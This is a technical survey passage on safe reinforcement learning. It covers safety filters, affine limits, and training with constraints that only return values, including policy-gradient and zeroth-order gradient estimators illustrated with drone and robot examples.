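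This example assumes that the drone flies at exactly the commanded velocity. If the command sets acceleration instead, it has no immediate effect on how fast h changes, and the barrier must account for stopping distance. A drone flying at 4 metres per second that can brake at 2 metres per second squared needs 4 metres to stop. The guarantee can fail if the drone brakes more weakly than assumed.

*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) notes that constructing a valid barrier for a nonlinear system is generally difficult, and that the barrier usually covers only part of the truly safe region. The filter therefore blocks some safe actions. A predictive filter doesn't need a large precomputed safe region because it plans a short safe trajectory at every step, but it has to solve that planning problem while the system is running.

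Another option is to learn B from experience, without an explicit model. *FAITH* (2026) notes that searching for the nearest safe action can then be slow in many action dimensions. If no action satisfies the constraint, the projection also doesn't identify the least harmful one. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) handles this case by switching to a learned fallback policy whenever a fixed number of search steps finds no certified action. But if the certificate and the fallback are both learned, neither offers the guarantee of a barrier built on a correct model.

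A filter that works correctly can still keep a system from completing its task. For example, if a robot always drives straight toward a target on the far side of a long wall, the filter removes the part of its motion that points into the wall. The robot then slides along the wall until it is directly opposite the target and stops there permanently. Chen and colleagues call such a resting point an undesired equilibrium, and also describe filtered systems that circle endlessly or drift away. They eliminated stable undesired equilibria in obstacle-avoidance simulations by tuning the controller and the filter together. Their method covers linear systems with linear controllers. When the safe region surrounds an obstacle, no tuning can remove every undesired equilibrium, and the best achievable result is a single unstable one, which the system can escape with a slight disturbance.

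A filter also protects only against the hazards its designer specified. In the driving simulations of *ShieldNN* (2020), a filter for avoiding obstacles made all three trained agents safer around them, but agents that had trained with the filter hit the curb more often.

### An affine limit in an unknown environment

*POLICEd RL* (Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr, 2024) guarantees that a robot stays within a limit without requiring equations for its motion. The limit must be affine, meaning that a weighted sum of the state variables must not exceed a constant (C·s ≤ d). For example, the limit can cap the height of a robot arm's hand if height is one of the state variables. The environment can be a black box that returns the robot's motion for any chosen state and action.

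The method places a buffer just inside the limit, where C·s is between d − r and d, and trains the policy to push the robot back whenever it enters, so that it can't cross the buffer and break the limit. Checking every point in the buffer would be impossible, so Bouvier and colleagues make the network affine there, which means each action is a weighted sum of the state variables plus a constant. The buffer is a polytope, a shape with flat sides and a finite number of corners, and an affine function on a polytope always reaches its maximum at a corner.

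The robot's real motion is usually not affine, so the proof must allow for error. Let ε be the largest difference between the real rate of change of C·s and an affine approximation to it, anywhere in the buffer and for any action. The engineer checks that the policy makes C·s fall at a rate of at least 2ε at each corner. The approximate rate at the corners is then at most −ε. Since the approximation is affine, its rate is at most −ε throughout the buffer, and the real rate is at most −ε + ε = 0. If ε is 0.02 metres per second for the robot arm, its hand must move down at 0.04 metres per second or more at every corner.

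The corner check needs only evaluations of the environment, not derivatives or a model. But ε has to cover the error across the whole buffer, and an estimate from sampled points may miss where the error is largest. The number of corners also grows quickly with the number of state variables. A box-shaped buffer has 128 corners with seven variables and 16,384 with fourteen.

Bouvier and colleagues assume deterministic motion and a single affine limit, and they require actions to affect the rate of change of C·s directly. For a limit on position, a speed command meets this requirement but an acceleration command does not. The guarantee also holds only if the trained policy passes the check at every corner. The result is attractive because, under these conditions, the trained network can run without a filter.

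### Training with the correction in place

Adding the filter only after training can hurt performance because, as *FAITH* notes, the nearest safe action isn't necessarily the best one for the task. If the filter is active during training, the policy can learn to avoid situations that trigger it. *Turning Safety into Competence* therefore uses the same filter in training and in deployment.

A policy trained with a filter can come to depend on it. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) warns that the policy may perform badly if someone later removes the filter, because it has never experienced the consequences of the unsafe actions it proposed. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) suggests gradually reducing the probability of applying the filter, so that the policy can learn from its mistakes. This approach is suitable when the filter is overcautious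 and violations do little damage, but the filter should stay if a violation would be catastrophic.

Keeping the filter also protects against changes in the task. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019), a learned policy balanced a pole on a cart with perfect safety without a filter, and adding one only reduced its reward. When runs lasted longer than those in training, the unfiltered policy was almost never safe, while the filtered one remained 100% safe.

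Training a policy only on safe data does not remove the need for a filter. In *ActSafeGuard*, Ma, Jin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two large robot models, π₀.₅ and Fast-WAM, on demonstrations of four tasks for a two-armed robot. They set each joint's position limits to its smallest and largest positions in the demonstrations, so every demonstration met them. In situations similar to the demonstrations, π₀.₅ still met these limits on only 51% of steps, and Fast-WAM on only 23%.

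These figures probably exaggerate the danger. The limits leave no margin, and a step fails if any one of 12 joints is even slightly outside its range. Many of the published limits are exactly zero, which suggests that some joints rest at the edge of their range, where the smallest error counts as a violation. The models still completed most of their tasks. But the experiment shows that imitating feasible behaviour doesn't keep a network within the limits, even if it exceeds them only slightly.

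Both models generate a sequence of actions by starting from random numbers and refining them in several steps. ActSafeGuard starts from numbers within the limits and shortens any refinement that would cross one. If a joint is at 0.6 with a limit of 1, and the next refinement would add 0.8, only 0.4 is available. The layer therefore halves the refinement for all joints, whereas projection would cut back only this joint. As long as the limits define a convex region, the actions stay inside it after every refinement.

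| Model and limits | Steps within limits, no correction | Task success, no correction | Task success, projection in use only | Task success, ActSafeGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₀.₅, position | 51.4% | 75.3% | 74.8% | 80.3% |
| π₀.₅, position and speed | 48.1% | 75.3% | 76.3% | 81.5% |
| Fast-WAM, position | 23.0% | 83.3% | 76.3% | 82.0% |
| Fast-WAM, position and speed | 20.0% | 83.3% | 75.5% | 83.0% |

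Projection and ActSafeGuard both met the limits on every step. ActSafeGuard did so with little or no loss of task success, and its advantage comes at least partly from training through the correction. The layer passes back gradients, and the network learns from these how to redirect a refinement along the boundary. When Ma and colleagues blocked the gradients through the shortening factor, success on one task with position and speed limits fell from 98% to 3%, although every step stayed within the limits. On another task, with position limits only, success fell only from 97% to 95%.

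The layer needs limits in explicit form so it can calculate where a refinement would cross them. Limits on joint positions and speeds already have this form, but someone must first translate a rule like "Don't knock over the glass" into limits on the robot's commands.

### Teaching the correction to the policy

*Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (Cao and Borrelli, 2026) uses a filter only during training, so the trained network drives without it. The network learns to imitate an expert driver in a simulated car race. After each imitation step, it takes up to eight safety steps, which pull its actions toward the nearest actions that the filter accepts.

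The expert is fast but often leaves the permitted part of the track. The table gives the share of episodes with a violation and the average lap time:

| Driver | Violating episodes | Lap time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 25.8% | 5.171 |
| Expert with the filter in use | 0% | 5.219 |
| Network imitating the expert | 15.3% | 5.144 |
| Network imitating the filtered expert | 6.7% | 5.189 |
| Network with the best penalty weight | 5.8% | 5.136 |
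| Network with interleaved safety steps | 1.0% | 5.139 |

Interleaving cut violations from about 15% to 1% without slowing the car, while penalty training at its best weight left about six times as many violations as interleaving. Interleaving took more computation, using up to nine steps where penalty training used one combined step. Computation alone doesn't seem to explain the result, because 5.7% of episodes still had violations when Cao and Borrelli gave penalty training as many safety calculations. However, they ran that test at a penalty weight of 10, not at the best weight of 0.1, which would have been the most demanding comparison.

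Interleaving also has a weight, which scales its safety steps. At weights of 10 and 100, 1.2% of episodes had violations. At weights of 1 and below, 12.7% did, compared with 9.1% for the penalty method at the same weights. The engineer therefore still has to choose a large enough weight, but in these tests a much larger one did no harm, whereas a large penalty weight made the car slower and less safe.

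Cao and Borrelli's theory predicts that violations on the training states shrink by a constant factor with each safety step. If every step removed 30% of the remaining violation, eight steps would leave about 6%. The prediction assumes that each step moves the network's actions fairly directly toward their safe replacements. In a simpler control problem, where about 70% of states needed a correction, interleaving worked much as predicted and left violations in at most 1% of episodes.

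The assumption fails in the race. The filter changed the action in only 6 to 7.5% of the states used for the safety steps, but the network uses the same weights for every state, so 88 to 95% of the resulting squared change in behaviour occurred in states that needed no correction. The improvement came mainly from the training data. The network drives during training and the expert then supplies the correct action for each state it reaches, so a safer network collects safer examples. When Cao and Borrelli trained new networks by plain imitation, 3.6% of episodes had violations with data from an interleaved run, compared with 30.6% with data from a plain run.

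Even where the theory applies, its guarantee covers only the states in the training data, not unfamiliar states the car may drift into. Cao and Borrelli therefore still consider it sensible to have a filter as a fallback in deployment. Their filter tries 57 actions close to the proposed one and predicts whether, after each, the car could brake and steer back to the centre without leaving the track. The filter doesn't need to differentiate the track limit, but it does need a model that can predict this from the car's current state.

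## What can be learned from a constraint that only returns values

Many safety checks don't provide a model of the system or an explicit formula for the limit. For example, a crash simulator runs a policy and returns a number or a pass/fail result, and the engineer has to train the policy using only that output.

### Values without slopes

In pointwise evaluation, the engineer chooses weights θ and receives g(θ), or a noisy estimate of it if outcomes are random or reviewers disagree. This doesn't give the slope of g at θ or its value at any other weights. Cao, Borrelli and Joa (2025), in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection*, assume this kind of access to g for a neural controller that must keep a system stable. They can compute g for any weights by running the controller, but they don't assume a formula for its derivatives. Because they can't run the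 controller from every possible state, they evaluate it on selected safety-critical scenarios. A controller that passes satisfies the constraint in those scenarios but may violate it in others.

A constraint that returns only values may have a useful slope that it doesn't return, or no useful slope at all. Suppose a car's braking policy has a single weight θ and stops the car after θ metres, with a wall at 10 metres. If a simulator returns the margin g(θ) = θ − 10, the slope is 1, and an engineer could recover it by comparing two nearby evaluations. If the simulator instead returns 0 when the car stops in time and 1 when it hits the wall, the slope is zero everywhere except at the wall, where the value jumps, so the gradient would be useless even if the simulator supplied it.

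Pointwise evaluation is easy to confuse with three other situations. One is a constraint that has a known formula but is hard to differentiate. Entesari and Fazlyab's limit on the share of degraded answers was such a constraint, and they could replace the count with a ramp because they had its formula. This isn't possible when the values come from a simulator or a reviewer, because neither provides a formula.

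In other cases the constraint must be learned from data. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026) starts from a fixed record of past episodes, each with a single label that shows whether a safety monitor stopped it. The method has to infer which steps were dangerous before it can train a policy. This is harder than pointwise evaluation because the cost of a new θ can't be queried.

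A constraint can also be hidden, meaning the problem statement leaves it out. Le Digabel and Wild (2015), in *A Taxonomy of Constraints in Simulation-Based Optimization*, give the example of minimising f(log x) without mentioning that x must be positive. The optimiser encounters this limit only when the program fails.

### Four distinctions

Le Digabel and Wild classify constraints by the information they give a search. A constraint is quantifiable if the check measures how far a solution is inside the limit, how far over it, or both. A nonquantifiable constraint gives only pass or fail. For example, suppose a program must finish within 10 seconds and the computer stops it at that point. This constraint is quantifiable because the engineer can measure how much time a successful run had left, though not how long a failed run would have taken.

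A constraint is relaxable if the simulation still produces meaningful results when a candidate violates it. A search may then pass through infeasible candidates, as long as its final answer is feasible. This definition covers only whether the results are informative, and a car that hits a pedestrian may still produce valid data. Anyone who trains in the real world must therefore also consider whether a violation does harm.

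The remaining two distinctions are whether checking the constraint requires running a simulation (simulation-based) or not (a priori), and whether the problem statement includes the constraint (known) or not (hidden). The four distinctions give nine classes rather than sixteen because a hidden constraint is always nonquantifiable, unrelaxable and simulation-based. Each class has a four-letter code, with Q or N for quantifiable or nonquantifiable, R or U for relaxable or unrelaxable, A or S for a priori or simulation-based, and K or H for known or hidden.

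Typical safety checks on a policy fit into the scheme as follows:

| Check | What it returns | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Collision margin in a simulator | Distance to the nearest obstacle | QRSK |
| Flag for a crash of the simulated vehicle | Crash or no crash | NRSK |
| Unexplained failure of the simulator itself | Nothing, or an error | NUSH |
| Stability formula for a linear system | Distance from instability | QUAK |
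| Test suite with a count | Share of tests passed | QRSK |
| Test suite with an overall result | Pass or fail | NRSK |
| Human reviewer | Approve or reject | NRSK |

A car crash and a program crash belong in different classes because a simulator can model a wrecked car and still return its speed, whereas a program that stops without explanation returns nothing. The stability limit is unrelaxable if the task loss is summed over an unlimited run, since the sum can be infinite for an unstable controller. For a neural controller, checking stability usually requires simulation too, which changes the A to an S. The reviewer's verdict counts as simulation-based because someone must run the policy to produce the behaviour under review.

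Some of these entries depend on details. If a failed test means the program doesn't compile, nobody can measure its speed, and the limit becomes unrelaxable. A reviewer who gives marks out of ten provides a quantifiable check. The scheme doesn't cover noise, although Le Digabel and Wild list stochastic constraints among its possible extensions.

A constraint's class determines which training methods make sense. Penalty and multiplier methods require evaluating the task loss of infeasible policies, so they need a relaxable constraint. If the constraint is unrelaxable, the search must start from a feasible point and stay feasible. With a quantifiable constraint, the engineer can fit a curve to past values and predict new ones, while pass/fail results support only a classifier that separates good candidates from bad. On a single run, a violation penalty based on a pass/fail flag is the same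 for a scratched bumper as for a wreck. If the limit is unrelaxable, a priori checks should normally come before any computationally intensive simulation, because a candidate that fails them needs no further testing.

Hidden constraints provide the least information. The usual treatment is to score every failed run as infinitely bad, which keeps the search away from that point but doesn't indicate where to go instead. Wessing (2016), in *Towards a Systematic Development Process of Optimization Methods*, includes the four distinctions in a checklist for engineers and their clients, and calls hidden constraints the worst kind because they amount to faulty software. This is a little too strong, since the logarithm in the earlier example works correctly, but it is good advice to ask about such limits before training starts.

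A team can often change a check so that it belongs to a class of constraint that is easier to handle. A simulator that already computes distances can report the smallest distance instead of a crash flag, and documented error codes turn a hidden constraint into a known one. These changes may improve training more than a better optimiser would.

*Adaptive direct search algorithms with relaxable and quantifiable constraints* (Audet, Denorme and colleagues, 2026) uses the taxonomy, which one of its authors co-wrote, to define the problems its method covers. Suppose a search has found a feasible policy with a loss of 5 and two infeasible policies with a loss of 3, which exceed the limit by 0.1 and 0.4. An extreme barrier assigns an infinite loss to both infeasible policies, so the search learns nothing more from them. The progressive barrier of Audet and colleagues squares the violations, giving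 0.01 and 0.16, and prefers the policy with the smaller one because their losses are equal. It keeps that policy as a second starting point and lowers the permitted violation as the search proceeds. The constraint must be quantifiable so that the search can measure the violation, and relaxable so that the loss of a policy that breaks the limit is still meaningful.

### A gradient from sampled costs

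The taxonomy treats a check as a black box that receives θ and returns an answer. In reinforcement learning, the engineer can often inspect the policy even if the safety check is opaque. If the policy samples its actions and the limit applies to an average over rollouts, this access is enough to estimate ∇g without differentiating the check.

Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, derive the policy-gradient estimator for rewards, and the same steps work for costs. Let τ be a rollout, c(τ) its cost and p(τ; θ) its probability under the policy. The average cost is

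C(θ) = Σ p(τ; θ)·c(τ),

where the sum runs over all possible rollouts. Changing θ doesn't change the cost of any particular rollout. It changes only how often that rollout occurs, so

∇C(θ) = Σ c(τ)·∇p(τ; θ).

Nobody can list every rollout, and this sum is not yet an average that sampling could estimate. But the slope of a logarithm is ∇log p = ∇p / p, which means that ∇p = p·∇log p. Substituting this gives

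∇C(θ) = E[ c(τ)·∇log p(τ; θ) ],

where E is again the average over rollouts from the current policy.

The probability of a rollout is a product of the probability of its starting state, the policy's probability π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) of each action, and the environment's probability of each next state. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The starting state and the environment's responses do not depend on θ, so their slopes are zero and only the policy's terms remain:

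∇C(θ) = E[ c(τ)·Σ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) ],

where this sum runs over the steps of the rollout.

To use the formula, an engineer runs the policy many times, multiplies the cost of each rollout by the summed gradients of its actions' log-probabilities, and averages the results. An ordinary backward pass through the policy network computes these gradients. The formula uses only the cost's value, and *Gradient Estimation and Variance Reduction in Stochastic and Deterministic Models* (2024) confirms that the cost need not be differentiable or even continuous. For a limit g(θ) = C(θ) − d, the average also estimates ∇g, because the budget d is constant.

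Suppose a drone takes a shortcut with probability q = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) and a longer route otherwise. The shortcut ends in a crash 20% of the time and the longer route never does. At θ = 0 the two routes are equally likely, and the slope of log q is 1 − q = 0.5. In 1,000 flights, the drone will take the shortcut about 500 times and crash about 100 times. A list of which flights crashed is the only flight data needed to estimate the slope of the crash rate. Each crash contributes 1 × 0.5 and every other flight contributes zero, so the estimate is 100 × 0.5 / 1,000 = 0.05. Differentiating the crash rate 0.2q directly gives 0.2 × q(1 − q), which is also 0.05.

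This is why CPO, primal-dual training and many other constrained methods can use pass/fail costs. The same approach works for language models, which sample each token from probabilities that the network computes. If a reviewer approves or rejects individual answers, each answer is a rollout and the reviewer's verdict is its cost.

Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, apply the idea to the probability that a whole rollout stays safe. They suggest that researchers had often limited expected costs instead because no explicit gradient of this probability was available. Their gradient formula has the same form as the one above, because the probability is the average of a score that is 1 for a safe rollout and 0 for an unsafe one. The same scores can be used to adjust the multiplier. If the operator permits violations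 in 1% of rollouts, each unsafe rollout raises the multiplier by 0.99 times its step size and each safe one lowers it by 0.01 times that step size, so the changes cancel out when exactly 1% of rollouts are unsafe.

A single result for a long rollout gives every action the same share of blame. If a drone crashes at step 500, the estimator assigns as much blame to the harmless turn at step 3 as to the mistake at step 499. With enough rollouts, the undeserved blame cancels out because harmless actions also occur in safe flights. When the check returns a constraint value at each step, the engineer can weight each action by only the later values, which Shen and colleagues show leaves the estimator's average unchanged. Subtracting a constant from every value also leaves the average unchanged, and a well-chosen constant reduces the noise.

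The policy's probabilities must also change smoothly with its weights, and changing the weights must not make impossible actions possible. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) gives an example that breaks this rule. Suppose a policy picks a speed uniformly between 0 and θ, and the cost equals the speed. The average cost is θ/2, so its slope is 1/2. Every permitted speed has probability density 1/θ, whose logarithm has slope −1/θ, so the estimator averages (θ/2) × (−1/θ) = −1/2. The sign is wrong because the estimator leaves out the higher speeds that become possible as θ grows. Training the policy to reduce this cost would therefore raise its top speed. Most common policies avoid the problem by giving every action some probability at every θ, as a normal distribution does.

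### Where the estimator fails or weakens

A deterministic controller always takes the same action in a given state, so it has no action probabilities to adjust and the derivation does not apply. Changing θ changes the action itself, and predicting the effect on cost would require the slope of the environment's response. Cao, Borrelli and Joa need a different method because both their controller and the system it controls are deterministic.

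Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, train with added randomness and switch it off afterwards. The noise can apply to each action, or to the weights once per rollout. They show that switching it off changes the average cost by at most

L·σ·√d,

where σ is the size of the noise, L measures how sharply the cost can respond to it, and d is here the number of quantities that receive noise. With σ = 0.01, σ·√d is 0.02 for a drone with four motor commands and 1 for a network with 10,000 weights. The comparison isn't quite as lopsided as this looks, because L differs between the two cases and depends on the length of the rollout when the noise applies to actions.

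The bound assumes that a small change in the controller changes the average cost only slightly. A pass/fail check on a deterministic system can break this assumption. Suppose a drone's shortest route leads straight at a thin post, and the drone crashes if its path passes within 1 centimetre of the post's centre. Training noise shifts the path sideways with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, so the drone crashes in about 8% of flights and stays within a 10% limit. When the engineer switches off the noise for deployment, the drone hits the post every time, so the deployed controller needs its own test.

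Worst-case limits cause a different difficulty because they depend on a maximum over disturbances, while the estimator averages over rollouts. An engineer can use the estimator to reduce the probability of violation, but a gust that never occurs in the sampled flights has no effect on the estimate. *SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compares the costs of recent rollouts with a safe reference distribution to detect rare catastrophes that an average can hide. When the high-cost end of the recent distribution drifts away from the reference, the method switches from improving reward to recovering safety. In simulated control tasks, this substantially reduced the number and severity of violations during training. The method still depends on what the rollouts contain, so it doesn't provide a worst-case guarantee.

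Some limits apply to the network as a whole. For example, a regulator might cap the largest change in steering that a small sensor error could cause in any situation, and a verification program might return a single verdict on the finished network. Because this verdict is not an average of scores for individual rollouts, sampling actions doesn't provide an estimate of its gradient. The same is true when a reviewer studies a whole model for a week and then approves or rejects it. In these cases the engineer can only evaluate g at particular settings of the weights, and must vary the weights to learn how g changes.

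Even when all the conditions hold, the estimator can get very little information if violations are rare. Suppose a policy crashes once in 10,000 flights, ten times the rate the operator permits. A batch of 1,000 flights has a 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%, chance of containing no crash. In those batches every cost is zero, so the estimated gradient is zero and the multiplier falls. The estimator remains unbiased only because the other 10% of batches give, on average, about ten times the true slope. The engineer would need about 30,000 flights to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash.

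Scoring safe flights as 1, as Chen and colleagues do, avoids updates of exactly zero but doesn't add information. If the summed slopes are about as large in safe flights as in crashes, this scoring makes the random error from 1,000 flights roughly 300 times as large as the true gradient, compared with about 3 times when only crashes get a nonzero score. The second version of Chen and colleagues' estimator uses a learned prediction of whether the rest of the flight will be safe. It can get a signal from incomplete or uneventful flights if the learned prediction reflects danger.

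Another remedy is to look for failures deliberately. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) warns that ordinary random testing can miss failures. Its method learns which situations caused failures in weaker versions of an agent, tests the final agent mostly in similar situations, and corrects for this selection so that the estimated failure rate stays unbiased. For a simulated humanoid and car, this found failures in minutes to hours instead of days. Measuring the margin to failure can also help, because near misses are far more common than crashes, but the engineer then has to decide what margin is too small.

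A learned cost model doesn't solve the problem if its training data contain no violations. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) shows this with a choice between a safe action, with reward 0 and cost 0, and an unsafe one, with reward 1 and cost 1, where the permitted cost is 0. Because the training data don't include the unsafe event, the model predicts a cost of 0 for both actions. Real violations keep raising the multiplier on the predicted cost, but that cost is 0, so the policy keeps choosing the unsafe action however large the multiplier becomes.

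## Estimating the missing gradient and what it costs

Where the policy-gradient estimator doesn't apply, the engineer has only the values of g at chosen weights. The standard methods all need more than this:

| Method | What it needs besides values of g | What it can do with values alone |
|---|---|---|
| Violation penalty | ∇g whenever the policy breaks the limit | Score and rank candidate policies |
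| Primal-dual training | ∇g in the update of the weights | Raise or lower the multiplier |
| Linearised update, as in CPO | ∇g at the current weights | Test the new policy, then shorten or reject the step |
| Barrier filter | A model of the motion and the barrier's derivatives | Detect that the system has left the safe region |
| Projection | An explicit description of the feasible set | Tell whether a point is feasible, but not which feasible point is nearest |

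The first three methods lack only the gradient ∇g, so an engineer can substitute an estimate and leave the rest of the method unchanged. Zeroth-order methods estimate the gradient from function values. A filter or a projection is harder to adapt because the slope at one point doesn't describe g over a whole region.

### One weight at a time

Let d now stand for the number of weights. To estimate a gradient by finite differences, the engineer evaluates g, adds a small amount r to one weight, evaluates g again and divides the change by r:

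slope for weight i ≈ [g(θ + r·eᵢ) − g(θ)] / r,

where eᵢ is the vector that changes only weight i. The full gradient takes d + 1 evaluations. In *A Zeroth-Order Extra-Gradient Method for Black-Box Constrained Optimization*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2025) show that the error in each slope is at most Lr/2, where L limits how fast the slope can change. If evaluations are exact, a small enough r therefore gives almost the true gradient.

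This works well for a controller with 20 adjustable gains, where each gradient takes 21 evaluations. A network with a million weights needs 1,000,001 evaluations per gradient, which would take about 694 days at one minute each. Running a thousand simulators in parallel would reduce this to about 17 hours, but training usually takes thousands of gradient steps.

### One random direction

The engineer can instead change all the weights at once, along a random direction u whose entries are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. One evaluation on each side gives the two-point estimator

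v = [g(θ + ru) − g(θ − ru)] / (2r) · u.

For small r, the fraction is close to u·∇g, the slope of g along u, so v is close to (u·∇g)u. To find its average, rotate the axes so that ∇g has length G and points along the first one. Then v = G·u₁·u. Its first entry, G·u₁², averages G, and every other entry, G·u₁·uᵢ, averages zero, so the estimate is correct on average. Its mean square length is

E‖v‖² = G²·E[u₁²(u₁² + u₂² + … + u_d²)] = G²·(3 + d − 1) = (d + 2)·G²,

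because u₁⁴ averages 3 and each product u₁²uᵢ² averages 1. With a million weights, the estimate is typically about a thousand times as long as the gradient, and nearly all of that length is noise. The cosine of the angle between u and ∇g is typically about 1/√d, or 0.001, which puts the direction within about 0.06 degrees of perpendicular.

Averaging over N directions divides the variance by N. To reduce the noise to the size of the gradient itself, the engineer needs about d directions and 2d evaluations, twice as many as for finite differences. Random directions are useful only because training can make progress with very poor gradients if the steps are small. Suppose the loss has a curvature of at most L in every direction. A step of −ηv then lowers it on average by at least

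ηG² − ½·L·η²·(d + 2)·G².

The best step size is 1/(L(d + 2)), which guarantees an average reduction of at least G²/(2L(d + 2)) per step. A step along the exact gradient guarantees G²/(2L), so it takes about d random-direction steps to match the guarantee of one exact-gradient step.

Abronin, Gasnikov and Dvinskikh (2026) prove in *Gradient-Free Methods for Stochastic Convex Optimization with Stochastic Functional Constraints* that, for any algorithm, there are convex problems on which the error after T pairs of evaluations is at least proportional to √(d/T), where d is the number of variables. On those problems, a hundred times as many variables require a hundred times as many evaluations for the same accuracy.

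Noise in the evaluations adds to the error, because the estimators divide that noise by the probe distance r. If an operator measures a crash rate over 1,000 flights with a standard error of 0.003, and r is 0.01, the estimated slope along u has a standard error of 0.003/(√2 × 0.01), or about 0.2. Reducing r to 0.001 raises this to about 2, while increasing r averages the slope over a longer distance.

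Abronin and colleagues reduce this noise by using the same random conditions for both probes, for example by flying both policies through the same gusts. Whatever the gusts add to both results cancels in the difference, but it remains in the measured value of g, which the engineer needs to decide whether a policy is feasible. In their bounds, the number of evaluations for estimating slopes grows with d, while the number for estimating constraint values depends on the noise, the required accuracy and, weakly, the number of constraints. The cancellation helps less with crash flags, because the slope estimate then depends on the few gusts in which one policy crashes and the other doesn't.

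### Checks that mislead a small probe

With a pass/fail check, such as whether the braking policy stops the car before a wall at 10 metres, two nearby probes usually give the same result, so the estimated slope is zero. If the car crashes in both probes, primal-dual training keeps raising the multiplier, but the penalty's estimated gradient stays zero. If the car stops after exactly 10 metres and r is 0.1, the probes give different results and the estimated slope is 1/0.2 = 5. With r = 0.01 it would be 50, so the estimate depends more on the engineer's choice of r than on the car's braking.

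*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) proves that random-perturbation estimates approach the true derivative for a broad class of objectives, including some discontinuous ones, if the perturbations shrink fast enough as the dimension grows. This result doesn't help with the braking check, because the check's true derivative is no more useful than the estimate.

Worst-case limits have kinks, where the slope changes abruptly. Suppose a drone overshoots by θ₁ in a gust from the left and by θ₂ in a gust from the right, and the limit applies to the larger of the two. When they are equal, reducing only one leaves the maximum unchanged, so a search that tests one reduction at a time finds no improvement, although reducing both together would help. A search along random directions can find the joint reduction, but the slope it measures jumps as the worst gust changes. *Optimal Algorithms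 for Nonsmooth Nonconvex Stochastic Optimization with Constraints* (2026) bounds the number of evaluations for losses with kinks, and the bound grows only in proportion to d. However, it assumes a known convex feasible set, which a worst-case limit from a simulator doesn't provide.

A probe is also a policy that someone has to run, and it may be unsafe. If the current policy is exactly at the limit and g is roughly linear nearby, one probe in almost every pair exceeds the limit. This is harmless in a simulator if the constraint is relaxable. On a real drone, every such probe is an unsafe flight, so the search has to stay some margin inside the limit, as zeroth-order barrier methods do.

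### Updating a few weights per step

*Query-Efficient Zeroth-Order Algorithms for Nonconvex Constrained Optimization* (Jin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) combines finite differences with primal-dual training. At each step, its method ZOB-GDA perturbs b randomly chosen weights one at a time to estimate the Lagrangian's slope for each. It then updates only those weights, and adjusts the multipliers using the constraint values it has already measured. A step takes b + 1 evaluations, each returning the loss and every constraint value.

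They prefer finite differences to random directions because random-direction estimates usually stay noisy near a constrained solution. The variance of such an estimate is proportional to the squared gradient. Without constraints, the gradient and the noise both vanish at the solution, but when a constraint sets the limit, the loss is usually still falling there, so the noise remains. In the earlier example of minimising (x − 2)² subject to x ≤ 1, the slope of the loss at the solution is −2. This argument is strongest when a method estimates the loss and the constraint along separate directions. If both use the same direction, their errors cancel at the solution once the multiplier is correct, but the multiplier usually isn't correct during training.

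A second version, ZOB-SGDA, damps the oscillation by adding a quadratic term that keeps the weights close to a slowly moving average of their past values. A point is stationary to within ε if a measure of the remaining slopes is at most ε. To find such a point, ZOB-GDA needs on the order of d/ε⁶ evaluations, and ZOB-SGDA needs on the order of d/ε⁴. Halving ε therefore multiplies the bound by 64 for ZOB-GDA and by 16 for ZOB-SGDA.

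Both results assume exact evaluations, smooth functions and a known cap on the multipliers. A stationary point may not be the best feasible policy, and the violation there is small only if the multipliers are below their caps. The guarantee applies on average to the best step in the run. Policies along the way may violate the constraints.

Jin and colleagues tested the methods on a 168-variable problem about the cost of reducing electricity loads in a network, and on an artificial problem with 1,000 variables. The table shows the average number of evaluations needed to get within 1% of the best objective value. Solutions also had to have zero constraint violation on the first problem and at most 0.01 on the second.

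| Method | How it estimates gradients | 168 variables | 1,000 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZOB-SGDA | Random blocks of 10 or 30 variables | 1,451 | 117,662 |
| ZOB-GDA | Random blocks of 10 or 30 variables | 1,519 | 126,533 |
| ZOAGP | Every variable, one at a time | 27,517 | 557,006 |
| ZO-MinMax | Random directions | 25,543 | 558,802 |
| SZO-ConEx | Random directions | Not reached | Not reached |

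The block methods needed far fewer evaluations. At one minute per evaluation, ZOB-SGDA would take about a day on the first problem and 82 days on the second. The theory explains little of this advantage, because its bound is the same for every block size. ZOB-SGDA needed 31,674 evaluations on the first problem when each block contained all 168 variables. Jin and colleagues recommend choosing the block size with short trial runs, which add to the total number of evaluations. They also expect the advantage to shrink when evaluations are noisy.

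### Looking one step ahead

The extra-gradient method of Zhou and colleagues reduces oscillation differently. It takes a trial step, estimates the gradients there, then uses them to take the actual step from the starting point.

Suppose the only constraint is x = 0 and there is no loss, so the Lagrangian is λ·x and λ can have either sign. Starting from x = 1 and λ = 0 with a step size of 0.5, an ordinary simultaneous update leaves x at 1 and raises λ to 0.5. The distance from the solution, where both are zero, grows from 1 to 1.12. The extra-gradient method uses this new point only to compute gradients, then steps from the original point. The gradient with respect to x at the new point is 0.5, so the step lowers x to 0.75 and raises λ to 0.5, and the distance falls to 0.90.

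If the loss and the constraints are convex and smooth, the random-direction version needs on the order of d/ε² evaluations to bring the loss within ε of the best and the constraints within ε of their limit. Finite differences need on the order of d/ε, but only if the evaluations are exact. Both guarantees apply to the average of the points visited, so individual points may break the limit. The guarantee for the random-direction version is weaker because it bounds the expected value of the constraint, so runs that end inside the limit can offset runs that end over it.

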